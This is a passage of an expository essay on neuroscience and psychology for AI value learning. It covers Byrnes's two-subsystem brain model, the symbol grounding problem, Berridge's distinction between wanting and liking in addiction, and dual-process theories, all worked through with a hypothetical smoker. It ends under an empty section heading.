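The learning subsystem has nonetheless grown much more in some lineages than in others. The telencephalon, which includes the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 77% in certain parrots, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. Byrnes infers that flexible intelligence needs a large learning subsystem. Parrots have no neocortex, so they fit this inference better than they fit MacLean's theory.

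### The grounding problem

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes uses an example to explain the main difficulty for his model. Your acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid, and it stings at once. Your cortex represents the remark as a pattern of active neurons. If the cortex learns from scratch, which neurons those are depends on your life so far. The genome can't connect them in advance to a circuit for hurt pride, because it contains no information about which neurons will come to represent Rita, politics or sarcasm.

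Even if the connection is learned, the learning algorithm needs a training signal, and the brain needs a way to determine when to send it. Byrnes calls this a *symbol grounding problem*, borrowing a term from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. The brain has a huge number of unlabeled learned concepts, and innate circuits have to respond to the right ones.

The steering subsystem can detect simple dangers with its own senses. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, detects simple patterns of shape and movement without help from the visual cortex. If a spider-like movement triggers an innate fear reaction, the thought assessors can learn what else predicts that reaction. A person can then become nervous when someone merely says there is a spider behind her.

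Newly hatched geese show how a crude detector could attach an instinct to one particular individual. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and then follows it around. Byrnes suggests that the gosling has a thought assessor reserved for "mother". During those hours, when the innate visual system detects anything roughly mother-like, it trains the assessor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The training then stops, so the assessor keeps responding to that object. The innate detector can be very crude, which would explain why goslings sometimes become attached to boots or boxes. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about such circuits and says he hasn't read deeply about imprinting.

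In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed a computer model that uses a similar strategy to learn about gaze. It starts with an innate ability to notice when one thing makes another move. The cause is often a hand, so the model learns to recognise hands. Then, by assuming that people look towards their hands, it can learn to tell where they are looking. Marblestone cites it as an earlier example of simple innate cues leading to complex concepts.

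### A possible circuit for compassion

Compassion is harder, because no simple shape or sound reliably shows what another person is feeling. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026) sketches a solution that combines innate detectors, learned predictions and control of attention. Suppose the smoker visits her sister, who is biting her nails.

1. The sister's face and voice trigger innate detectors in the brainstem. These set off what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*.
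2. The reflex turns the smoker's attention towards her sister and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body.
3. The smoker's cortex has learned concepts for bodily feelings, including tension. These concepts normally reflect her own state, but for this moment they depend on what she associates with her sister, so the concept of tension becomes active.
4. One of her thought assessors has learned, from times when she was paying attention to her own body, that this concept goes with real tension. It sends a tension signal to the steering subsystem.
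5. The signal arrives together with the social attention reflex. An innate circuit can treat that combination as a sign that someone else is tense, although it has no representation of sisters or nail-biting.

The assessor must not learn during these moments. If it did, it would gradually learn to ignore the concept of tension, because the concept would be active while the smoker's own body was relaxed. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain turns off this assessor's learning whenever attention is away from the body, while the assessor continues to make predictions.

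The steering subsystem then has to react to the other person's feelings. Byrnes suggests that it tracks whether that person is a friend or an enemy and how much is at stake in dealing with them. A simplified version is v = a·f·p, where v is the valence for the smoker, a is how much is at stake, f runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, and p is how pleased the other person seems. If the smoker's sister is displeased (p = −5), with f = 1 and a = 1, then v is −5, so the smoker has a reason to help. The same displeasure in an enemy (f = −1) gives +5, which is spite. If her boss is a friend but the stakes are twice as high (a = 2), the same displeasure from him gives −10.

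Byrnes thinks this circuit would also make people want approval. The reflex fires most when someone catches your eye or talks to you, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about you. You therefore get the most practice at responding to people's pleasure or displeasure with *you*. The smoker's embarrassment when her doctor asks about cigarettes could come from the same circuit as her sympathy for her sister.

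Deriving two motives from one circuit simplifies the theory but makes it harder to test. Compassion and the wish for approval vary somewhat independently between people. Byrnes explains this by differences in when the reflex fires, so finding a compassionate person who doesn't care about approval wouldn't refute the theory. There is evidence that rats will free a trapped companion only if they are friendly towards it, but Byrnes accepts that simpler mechanisms could explain this, such as an innate reward for hearing another rat's happy squeaks.

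Nobody has found the cells responsible for the social attention reflex. Byrnes suggests looking for them by tracing the outputs of the brainstem's innate face detectors. He is much more confident about the general division and the learned predictors than about this circuit. In his earlier account, he acknowledges that a critic could conclude that the grounding problem has no solution and that the cortex doesn't learn from scratch.

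### What the cell atlases show

If evolution had to specify the steering subsystem circuit by circuit, it might need many specialised kinds of cell, while the learning subsystem could grow by repeating a few kinds. Chen and Macosko (2026) argue in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that recent atlases of brain cells show this pattern.

Quanta Magazine's *New Cell Atlases Reveal Untold Variety in the Brain and Beyond* (2023) reports that one atlas identified more than 5,300 cell types in the mouse brain, and that a less complete survey of the human brain found at least 3,300 types of neuron. The mouse atlases found the greatest diversity beneath the cortex, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum, although many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially diverse. Richard Masland, who studied the retina, had estimated that the cortex might contain as many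 as 1,000 types. Different parts of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum mostly repeat the same types with modest variations, while most small regions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own distinctive types.

Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law. If a region has N neurons and k types of neuron, then

k = cNᵃ,

where c is a constant and the exponent a determines how quickly types accumulate. They report *sublinear* scaling for the learning subsystem, which means that a is below 1, and *superlinear* scaling for the steering subsystem, which means that a is above 1. To see what this implies, take a = 0.2 and a = 1.2 purely as illustrations. A region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the first case and about 16 times as many in the second.

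Superlinear scaling can't continue indefinitely, because each type needs enough cells to do its job and survive some damage. With a = 1.2, the average number of neurons per type falls by 37% for each tenfold increase in neurons. The pattern may describe the regions of existing brains without being a law about how brains must grow.

The atlases recorded gene use and location, and the main comparison is between regions of the mouse brain. Chen and Macosko infer from these data that the steering subsystem works as a biological reward function, and that it has many cell types because survival requires many different drives and reflexes. But a region can need specialised cells for reasons unrelated to reward. The retina, for example, has dozens of neuron types in precise circuits that process light. Swallowing, one of Chen and Macosko's own examples, requires the brainstem to coordinate dozens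 of muscles with breathing. The diversity is therefore better evidence of specialised innate circuits than of many innate goals.

The boundary doesn't match perfectly either. The thalamus is among the diverse regions, but Chen and Macosko list it in neither subsystem. They put the pallidum in the steering subsystem, whereas Byrnes puts most of the basal ganglia, which include the pallidum, in the learning subsystem.

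Their support for Byrnes's model is not independent, since they thank him for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. They also helped produce one of the mouse atlases, published in 2023. But they report that several atlases show the same pattern, and the counts of cell types don't depend on Byrnes's interpretation. A stronger test would be to predict, before looking, which regions of an unfamiliar animal's brain have many cell types.

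Comparisons between species give some support to the growth part of the argument. The human cortex has grown to about twice the size of the chimpanzee's in roughly six million years, and Chen and Macosko attribute this mainly to extra division of the cells that produce cortical neurons. Zaremba and colleagues found that excitatory neurons in the bird pallium have mostly diverged from those of mammals. This complicates the argument but doesn't contradict it, because learning regions can replace some of their cell types over time while keeping a similar number of types.

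### Innate structure in the cortex and change in the drives

Critics can object that the cortex is not uniform enough to be a general learning machine, because its regions have characteristic connections and people's brains tend to use the same regions for similar tasks. Byrnes can accept both observations, because his model allows genes to determine the cortex's architecture. Genes can prepare a region for visual input without specifying what a face looks like, just as engineers can design different neural networks for images and sound before training either. He attributes newborns' interest in faces to detectors in the brainstem, which draw their attention to faces while the cortex learns about them.

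The cell atlases can't settle this dispute. Two regions made from the same types of neuron could still be wired differently, and that wiring could hold useful innate content. It would count against Byrnes if the cortex were shown to represent something specific, such as an angry expression, before an animal had any chance to learn it. Even then, he could move that ability to the innate side of the model and keep the rest, though the grounding problem would become easier and his elaborate solution less necessary.

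The opposite objection is that the steering subsystem changes too. Chen and Macosko cite evidence that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter it. In one cited study, experience strengthened connections in the hypothalamus and so changed an innate social behaviour. They reply that these changes are like updating a variable in a program, such as how strongly to prioritise food, while the cortex builds up detailed knowledge of the world. The comparison is reasonable, but both subsystems can change their connections, so the boundary between them depends on how much each one learns and what it learns.

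Some circuits are hard to assign to either subsystem. Curiosity, for instance, might depend on how well the cortex is predicting its input, and a reader asked Byrnes whether it then really comes from the brainstem. Byrnes replied that the cortex could supply information about its own activity and an innate circuit could turn that information into reward, but he granted that assigning such a circuit to one subsystem is somewhat arbitrary. Songbirds raise the same difficulty, since cortical areas help compute how well a young bird's song matches its tutor's. Marblestone treats that comparison as something like a learned thought assessor, and adds that the birds suppress the error signals when singing to a mate. An innate circuit might therefore control when the comparison matters without performing it.

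Marblestone also sees fruit flies as support for the idea of many separate training signals. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which connect to different compartments of the mushroom body. This fits the idea of thought assessors well, but it doesn't show that mammals use them to solve the grounding problem.

Chen and Macosko discuss GLP-1 drugs, which are best known as treatments for diabetes and obesity but have also had some success against addiction. In animals, these drugs affect aversion to nicotine through circuits in the steering subsystem, but they also reduce drug-seeking through the striatum and hippocampus. So if the smoker took one and lost interest in cigarettes, that would not show which of the two subsystems her craving came from.

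### Values that outgrow the drives

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed *shard theory* in 2022, accept much of Byrnes's anatomy but describe the resulting values differently. A shard is a set of learned computations that similar past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in particular contexts. When a toddler enjoys some juice, the reward strengthens the computations that led her to reach for it, and seeing juice later activates them again. As she learns more about the world, the same shard can favour longer plans, such as asking to visit a grandmother who keeps juice in the fridge.

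On this view, a reward shapes what a person wants without being the thing she wants. Someone who has never taken heroin may believe that it would be intensely rewarding and still have no wish to try it, because her existing shards favour her health, her job and her family. An inverse reinforcement learner that assumed she was maximising innate reward would wrongly treat her refusal as an error. The smoker might have one shard active outside the pub and another active in the doctor's surgery, with no single reward function underlying both.

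Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, separates values from drives even further. He argued in 2023 that what are usually called human values, such as honour or justice, are mostly concepts people learn through language and culture. The cortex stores these concepts in a web of associations, including some with good or bad feelings, and the concepts are only loosely connected to innate rewards. Two people with similar drives could therefore have very different ideals because they grew up hearing different arguments and stories.

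Byrnes can agree that people don't usually aim at reward and that culture supplies most of their moral concepts. His model also allows the thought of heroin to have a negative valence for someone who has never tried it. He differs from shard theory and Millidge's account mainly on how much influence the innate drives retain. Byrnes thinks the steering subsystem keeps rating thoughts throughout life, so an ideal that never produced pride, sympathy or any other innate reaction would eventually lose its hold. In the other two accounts, established values can sustain themselves more easily.

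One could study this by following people whose drives change. If a treatment greatly reduced someone's desire for approval but left the rest of her mind intact, Byrnes would presumably expect her approval-based values to weaken as she thought about them without the usual reward. If those values lasted for many years, that would support rival accounts, provided that no other drive had begun to sustain them. This would be hard to check, since there is no complete list of drives.

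### Why a person's reward function would not reveal her values

For value learning, these disagreements matter less than a point on which all three accounts agree. What someone values depends on her innate rewards and on what has happened to her. If R is her innate reward function, H is her history and L is the learning process, her learned values are

W = L(R, H).

A neuroscientist who recovered R exactly would still be missing H.

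Suppose the smoker has a twin with the same innate reward function, including a strong drive for approval. At fifteen, the smoker spent her evenings with older cousins who handed her cigarettes and laughed at her jokes, while her twin joined a running club. If each evening with the cousins had a valence of 10 and α is again 0.3, the smoker's predicted valence for smoking reached about 9.7 after ten evenings, while her twin's stayed at zero. An AI system that knew only R could tell that both girls wanted approval, but not that one would later want cigarettes and the other a place in a marathon.

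The order of events can also matter. Suppose the twin tried dancing once and fell over, and the experience had a valence of −10, which lowered her prediction for dancing to −3. If she then avoided dancing, she would never find out that most evenings of it would have had a valence of 5. Someone with the same innate rewards who fell over on her tenth evening instead of her first might have gone on dancing for years. Each woman's preference is a predictable result of what she learned.

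Byrnes's model presents a further obstacle because its innate reward function takes learned predictions as inputs. A person's reward therefore depends on what she is thinking, as well as on the state of the world and her action. Two people can sit through the same dinner and receive different rewards because one of them believes the host despises her. To calculate a person's reward, an observer would need to know what her thought assessors had learned, so the history H affects her rewards as well as what she learns from them.

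The innate function also wouldn't show what is good for her. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the caribou still follow day length and arrive at the wrong time. Human drives that evolved when sugar was scarce and cigarettes didn't exist can go wrong in the same way.

A value learner could still use the model to form better questions. If the smoker wants to clear her debts, the learner could ask whether she is mainly worried about the collector's calls, ashamed in front of her sister, or attached to the idea of owing nothing. These motives would lead to different reactions if the calls stopped or her sister found out, but testing for them requires evidence about her life.

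Byrnes is more interested in giving an AI system suitable drives than in having it infer people's values. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he urges researchers to learn from biology what kind of reward function would make an AI system care about human welfare for its own sake. He expects future AI systems to resemble the brain more than language models do, and Marblestone notes that the two-part model has much less to offer AI safety if that forecast is wrong. If it is right, an AI system's goals would also depend on its history. Engineers who copied the circuit for compassion would still have to control what the system learned while the circuit was training it, including whom it came to treat as a friend.

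## Wanting something and liking it

In Byrnes's model, a thought with a high valence tends to lead to action, but the person may not enjoy the result. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, have argued since 1989 that the brain produces the pull of a reward and its pleasure in different ways. They call the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". The smoker may feel a strong urge when she sees a packet but get little enjoyment from the cigarette. If so, her purchases are a poor measure of how much she enjoys smoking.

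"Wanting", also called *incentive salience*, is an urge that often comes in bursts, when someone meets a reminder of a reward or vividly imagines the reward. The reminder grabs attention and becomes attractive in its own right. The quotation marks distinguish this urge from ordinary wanting, which includes having a goal one can state, such as quitting a drug by the summer. The two usually go together, but Berridge and Robinson point out in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016) that a recovering addict can sincerely want to stay off a drug and still "want" it.

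### Measuring pleasure in a rat

In the 1980s most researchers thought dopamine caused pleasure, because animals given dopamine-blocking drugs ate less and worked less for rewards. But an animal might stop working for food because it no longer enjoys eating, or because the prospect of enjoyment no longer motivates it. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by measuring effort, approach or choice. To measure "liking" separately, they need a test in which the animal doesn't have to seek or choose anything.

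Berridge measured "liking" by facial reactions to taste. Human babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, and apes, monkeys and rats have related expressions. In a taste reactivity test, an experimenter runs liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube, films its face and counts its reactions by playing the video in slow motion. Tongue protrusions and paw licks indicate "liking", while gapes and chin rubs indicate disgust.

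Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Twelve of the rats refused all food until the tests ended, 17 days after surgery. The researchers kept these 12 alive by tube feeding and reported their results. The 12 had lost an average of 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two regions that receive most of their dopamine from the midbrain. They ignored food under their noses, yet reacted to sugar in the mouth much as healthy rats did.

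One objection was that the faces might be brainstem reflexes, which could continue even if the rest of the brain no longer registered pleasure. So Berridge and Robinson gave the rats a pleasant new taste followed by lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats learned to react to that taste with disgust. This kind of learning can't change the reactions of a rat whose brainstem is cut off from its forebrain, so the reactions were more than brainstem reflexes.

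Another objection is that the remaining dopamine might have been enough for pleasure. Only three of the 12 rats had lost more than 99% in both regions, so this experiment is much better evidence that pleasure survives a severe loss of dopamine than that pleasure needs no dopamine. *Dopamine in the Brain* (2015) describes a more complete test in mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine. Given caffeine to get them moving, the mice could learn where to find food in a maze, and the researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards but not to like them or learn about them.

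### Moving one without the other

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reports that rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet rewards and work harder for food, but their "liking" reactions don't reliably change. In an earlier experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated the hypothalamus of rats through electrodes. The rats ate four times as much, but their faces showed no more pleasure at the taste and, if anything, more disgust. The current affects many systems besides dopamine, so the experiment is better evidence that wanting and liking are separate than that dopamine causes the wanting.

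An experiment that Robinson and Berridge call "wanting what hurts" further separates wanting from liking. Rats normally avoid an electrified rod after touching it once or twice. When researchers stimulated the amygdala during these encounters, the rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it, even though the shocks were still unpleasant.

"Liking" seems to depend on much smaller sites, which Berridge calls hedonic hotspots. The one in a rat's nucleus accumbens is about a cubic millimetre, a tenth of the structure. Opioids injected there make sugar more enjoyable, judging by the rat's facial reactions, but dopamine does not. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) adds another site.

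A designer would also look for evidence that "liking" can change while "wanting" stays fixed. Opioids are a poor test because they usually increase eating as well as "liking". The best example comes from a further experiment on the rats that had lost their dopamine. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes food taste better to rats, increased their "liking" reactions, but they still would not eat.

### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

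If "wanting" came only from remembered pleasure, an animal should never be drawn to a cue for something it has always found disgusting. Mike Robinson (a different Robinson) and Berridge tested this in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013). They trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. After one lever appeared, a salt solution three times as strong as seawater ran into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to retreat from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

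After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that made their bodies act as if short of sodium, a state they had never been in before, and the next day presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and began to sniff and nibble it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day, although they had not yet tasted salt in their new state. Their behaviour towards the other levers hardly changed. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

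*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes how this could work. In the version that Robinson and Berridge used for salt, the "wanting" that a cue triggers is roughly

W = r + log κ + γV(s′),

where r is the value the animal has learned, κ reflects the present state of its brain and body, and γV(s′) is the discounted value of whatever follows. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −2 and nothing follows it. In the rat's normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and W is −2. If sodium loss raises κ to 150, log κ is about 5 and W becomes 3. The rat approaches at once, and r has not changed.

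The equation is incomplete, because the same increase in κ would also have made the sugar lever more attractive. The brain must somehow match the need for salt to the memory of a salty taste. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found a similar reversal in the dopamine neurons of other rats. Tasting salt reduced the neurons' activity in normal rats, but after sodium loss it produced larger peaks in activity than sugar had.

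The salt experiment is less useful for separating "wanting" from "liking", because both changed. Over 80% of the rats made "liking" faces near the end of the lever's appearance. The experiment still shows that an urge can be far stronger than the animal's past enjoyment would justify.

### Addiction

Berridge and Terry Robinson's theory of addiction, *incentive sensitization*, starts from two facts that pleasure and withdrawal don't easily explain. People become addicted to nicotine, which isn't strongly pleasurable, and they relapse months after withdrawal has ended. The theory is that repeated doses of a drug, with gaps between them, make the dopamine systems of susceptible people overreact to anything associated with it. This sensitization can last for years. "Wanting" therefore grows, while "liking" stays the same or falls.

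In this account, craving depends heavily on cues and settings. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) mentions that flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they will soon be able to smoke. If craving were mainly a response to falling nicotine levels, it should build throughout the flight.

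Their review also describes several kinds of evidence from people:

- In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, but their liking for it stayed high and stable.
- Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce people's desire for more of a reward without reducing how much they say they like it.
- Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients on drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, for example to gamble or shop.
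- Cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose too small to feel. They insisted that both were placebos, but pressed the cocaine button more.

The drinkers' reports fit the theory, but they describe conscious desire and don't measure "wanting" directly. The cocaine experiment comes closer to a direct measure, and it suggests that asking people what they want can miss some of what motivates them.

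The main rival theory holds that people with addictions have too little dopamine activity. Nora Volkow and others have found that people with addictions have fewer dopamine receptors of one type and respond more weakly to the drugs themselves. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could cause both changes, and that the same people often respond unusually strongly to drug cues. They add that a hospital scanner is very different from the places where people take drugs, so it may suppress the response. The reply is plausible, but it lets their theory fit weak responses as well as strong ones. A better test would be to state in advance which settings should produce weak responses and which should produce strong ones.

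Others dispute how much the theory covers. Some think opioid addiction doesn't depend on dopamine in the same way. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) deny this. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the theory useful but incomplete, because it explains why motivation rises but explains little about what normally restrains it. Robinson and Berridge accept that poor self-control, withdrawal and social pressure also contribute to addiction.

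Researchers studying overeating can easily confuse measures of wanting and liking. *Food Reward Alterations during Obesity Are Associated with Inflammation in the Striatum* (2022) found that lean mice ate much more rich food than plain food, while obese mice had no preference, and treated this as a change in liking. But the test measured how much the mice ate, which Berridge would count mainly as "wanting". In people, *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* (2012) reports that those prone to binge eating respond faster to sweet, fatty foods when choosing between pictures of food, but such comparisons can't show whether the stronger wanting caused the overeating or resulted from it. Similarly, someone who eats less on a GLP-1 drug may enjoy food less, or may enjoy it as much but want it less, and her shopping can't show which.

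### Does dopamine contribute to pleasure after all?

The best-known contrary result comes from a study of music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2019) gave 27 healthy people a different pill in each of three sessions: levodopa, from which the brain makes dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. Neither the listeners nor the experimenters knew which pill was given in which session. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both the pleasure people took in music and their motivation to hear more of it, and risperidone reduced both.

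If dopamine affects only "wanting", the pleasure should not have changed. Robinson and Berridge's 2024 review doesn't discuss the study, but a defender of their view could answer in two ways. Much of the enjoyment of music comes from anticipating what comes next, so "wanting" may be part of the experience that people rate as pleasure. Dopamine may also act indirectly, through the brain's opioids. *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026) cites recent evidence that opioid receptors have a prominent role in the response to pleasurable music. Both answers are reasonable, but nobody could have predicted the result from the rats' facial reactions. The claim that dopamine has no part in pleasure is much better supported for sweet tastes than for music.

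Even for sweet tastes, the evidence depends on how liking is measured. Rats lick a sweet liquid in bursts, which get shorter when the liquid is less sweet. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that dopamine blockers also shorten the bursts, as if they had dulled the pleasure. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, a 2015 review, had already offered an explanation for such results: a rat has to approach the spout and choose to drink, so licking also depends on "wanting". That could be right, but if the theory's defenders set aside every measure that conflicts with facial reactions, the theory becomes hard to refute. Human ratings are a useful independent check, and Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes.

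Rolls raises a different objection in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*. He thinks we normally want things for their reward value, and that most exceptions involve artificial interference with dopamine or conditions such as addiction. Berridge agrees that "liking" and "wanting" usually occur together. For a value learner, how often they separate in daily life matters more than whether an electrode can separate them. If they rarely separate, what people buy is usually fair evidence of what they enjoy, except with addictive products such as cigarettes.

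### What choices reveal

Suppose the smoker buys a packet with probability 1/(1 + exp(−W)) each time she visits the shop, where W is the strength of her craving. When she started smoking, W was 1 and she bought a packet on 73% of her visits. After some years W is 3 and she buys on 95% of them, although each cigarette gives her the same pleasure as before. An inverse reinforcement learner that assumes noisy rationality will estimate that cigarettes have become three times as valuable to her, and if it does her shopping, it will buy them more reliably as her craving gets worse.

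The learner can also cause the choices it learns from. If it shows her a picture of her usual brand, the picture may trigger the urge, and the learner will record the sale as further evidence of what she values. The same can happen with feeds that hold people's attention against their own judgement.

A relapse is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks. Robinson and Berridge point out that someone who faces hundreds of strong temptations will probably give in eventually. If the smoker has a 99% chance of resisting each temptation, independently of the others, she has about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row and about a 5% chance of resisting 300. A learner that treats the one purchase as her real preference would ignore 99% of her decisions.

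The assistant could better distinguish wanting from liking by comparing what she orders on a quiet morning at home with what she buys when a packet is in view, and by asking her afterwards how much she enjoyed each cigarette. If the cue changes her purchases a great deal and her enjoyment very little, a high rate of buying is weak evidence of how much she likes smoking. This would not show that she wants to quit, though, since she might be content with a habit she barely enjoys.

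Rats and people share both "wanting" and "liking", and Berridge and Robinson place the circuits for each partly in the cortex and partly below it, so the two are not an old layer and a new one. "Wanting" relies on much the same dopamine pathway as Panksepp's SEEKING system, but "liking" is no more recent or more reasonable. "Wanting" can also go along with careful thought. For example, people with addictions can be ingenious about finding money and a dealer, and may have a new problem to solve each day.

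A designer who stopped trusting choices and maximised "liking" instead would still miss some of what people want. The smoker may enjoy every cigarette but want to quit because of her lungs. She may also want to visit a dying aunt, although she feels no urge to go and expects to hate every minute. The assistant would not learn from her purchases or facial expressions that it should book the train.

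## Fast and slow thinking as two sources of preference

*Dual-process theories* divide thought into a fast, automatic kind and a slow, deliberate kind. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the division famous, and Güss and Powell (2026) still rank it among the most influential ideas in cognitive psychology. Psychologists might attribute the smoker's reaching for a packet to fast thinking, and her plan to visit her dying aunt, which she feels no urge to do, to slow thinking. If her craving came from fast thinking and her wish to quit from slow thinking, a value learner could sort her preferences by how long they take to form.

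### Two systems with fixed traits

In its strong form, the theory assigns each kind of thinking to its own system, and each system has a fixed bundle of traits. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, listed the traits that psychologists most often put in the two bundles, including these:

| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Unconscious | Conscious |
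| Does many things at once | Does one thing at a time |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Works by association | Works by rules |
| Gives biased answers | Gives correct answers |
| Evolved early and resembles animal thinking | Evolved late and is distinctively human |
| Basic emotions | Complex emotions |

Only some theorists include the last two rows, which describe one system as an old mind and the other as a new one. This division has many of the same problems as MacLean's triune brain.

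A standard example is a puzzle about a bat and a ball that cost $1.10 together. The bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. According to the strong theory, System 1 produces the answer 10 cents, and people reach 5 cents only if they make the effort to use System 2.

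Kahneman's version is *default-interventionist*, meaning that fast thinking produces a response and slow thinking may then change it. The smoker, for example, buys the packet unless she stops to think. In rival versions, both kinds of thinking start together and compete. A value learner built on Kahneman's version would make her stop and think before answering its questions, and would trust her second answer more than her first.

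### A weaker theory

Evans and Stanovich helped put the two bundles together but no longer defend them. They now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead of "System 1" and "System 2", because the older names suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They define the two types by very few features. Type 2 thinking needs *working memory*, the small store that holds a phone number while you dial it. It also involves *cognitive decoupling*, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. Type 1 processes are autonomous, which means they run whenever something triggers them, without needing controlled attention. The other traits in the table often accompany one type or the other but don't define it.

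On this definition, Type 1 processes include emotional reactions and anything a person has practised until it became automatic, so a fast preference need not be primitive. For example, the smoker's practised refusal of a friend's cigarette is Type 1.

A fast preference need not be mistaken either. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that intuition causes all bad thinking and deliberation always gets things right. They distinguish benign environments, where familiar cues lead to good choices, from hostile ones, such as advertisements and supermarket layouts, where other people arrange the cues for their own profit. So the smoker's quick choices at a vegetable stall she has used for years may be good evidence of what she likes, but her quick choices beside a display of cigarettes may not be. To tell the two apart, a value learner would have to know who arranged the options and why, since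 she chooses equally fast in both places.

Stanovich also divides Type 2 thinking into the *algorithmic mind* and the *reflective mind*. The algorithmic mind is the ability to hold back a response and simulate alternatives, which intelligence tests roughly measure. The reflective mind is a person's higher goals and habits of thought, such as how much evidence she collects before deciding. It starts the override, which the algorithmic mind carries out. This division corrects the idea that deliberation has preferences of its own, since a smoker with a powerful algorithmic mind and no wish to quit would use that ability to get cigarettes.

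### Cheap cigarettes and bad logic

Much of the evidence for two types of thinking comes from puzzles in which logic and belief conflict. In 1983, Evans and two colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, and so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the premises show only that some cigarettes are not addictive. People accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. For valid arguments, the figures were 89% and 56%.

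These results show that logic and belief both affect people's answers, but Evans and Stanovich concede that a single process could weigh both. They rely more on experiments in which people had to answer quickly or while remembering something else. Under this pressure, the influence of logic fell and that of belief rose. If the pressure had merely made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both influences would have shrunk.

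That is decent evidence for a difference in kind, though a critic can say that a single process switches to an easier rule under pressure. Evans and Stanovich answer that the two types of response also involve different brain areas and that intelligence predicts only one of them. They add that people who solve such puzzles can usually explain how, but nobody reports following a bias. For example, in a well-known puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, many people pick the cards the rule mentions and then justify the choice by appealing to logic.

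The invented justifications matter for value learning. If the smoker says she bought a packet because it was on offer, she may be reporting the cause or making up a reason afterwards, and she may not know which.

### Traits that don't travel together

The psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that the concepts behind two-system theories were unclear and the evidence insufficient. In particular, they doubted that the traits assigned to each system really occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer later pointed out that six traits with two possible values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, while a theory with two fixed sets of traits allows only two of these combinations. Evans and Stanovich reply that no theory in psychology could pass such a test, and that theirs doesn't need to.

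In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh challenged the practice of sorting mental processes into two types by whether they are conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argued that nobody had shown these features to be correlated, that there were good reasons to think they weren't, and that the features themselves were incoherent. Some processes mix features of both types. Typing a familiar password, for example, is intentional but takes almost no effort, and the person may be unable to say which keys she pressed.

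Pennycook and colleagues (2018), including Evans, Stanovich and De Neys, replied that the criticism was out of date. They argued that dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides thinking into two types, whether or not other features correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that such a theory could make no predictions. They also quoted recent passages in which several of their opponents still described one type as fast and effortless and the other as slow and demanding.

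Melnikoff and Bargh go too far when they say that a single defining feature predicts nothing. If a process needs working memory, then giving someone a pattern to remember should disrupt it, which experimenters can test. But their criticism is serious for value learning, because a shopping assistant can't observe the smoker's working memory. It can observe how long she hesitates, but this is useful only if speed is a good guide to the type of thinking. Hesitation has other causes, and she may take longest when she likes two options about equally.

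### Right answers without deliberation

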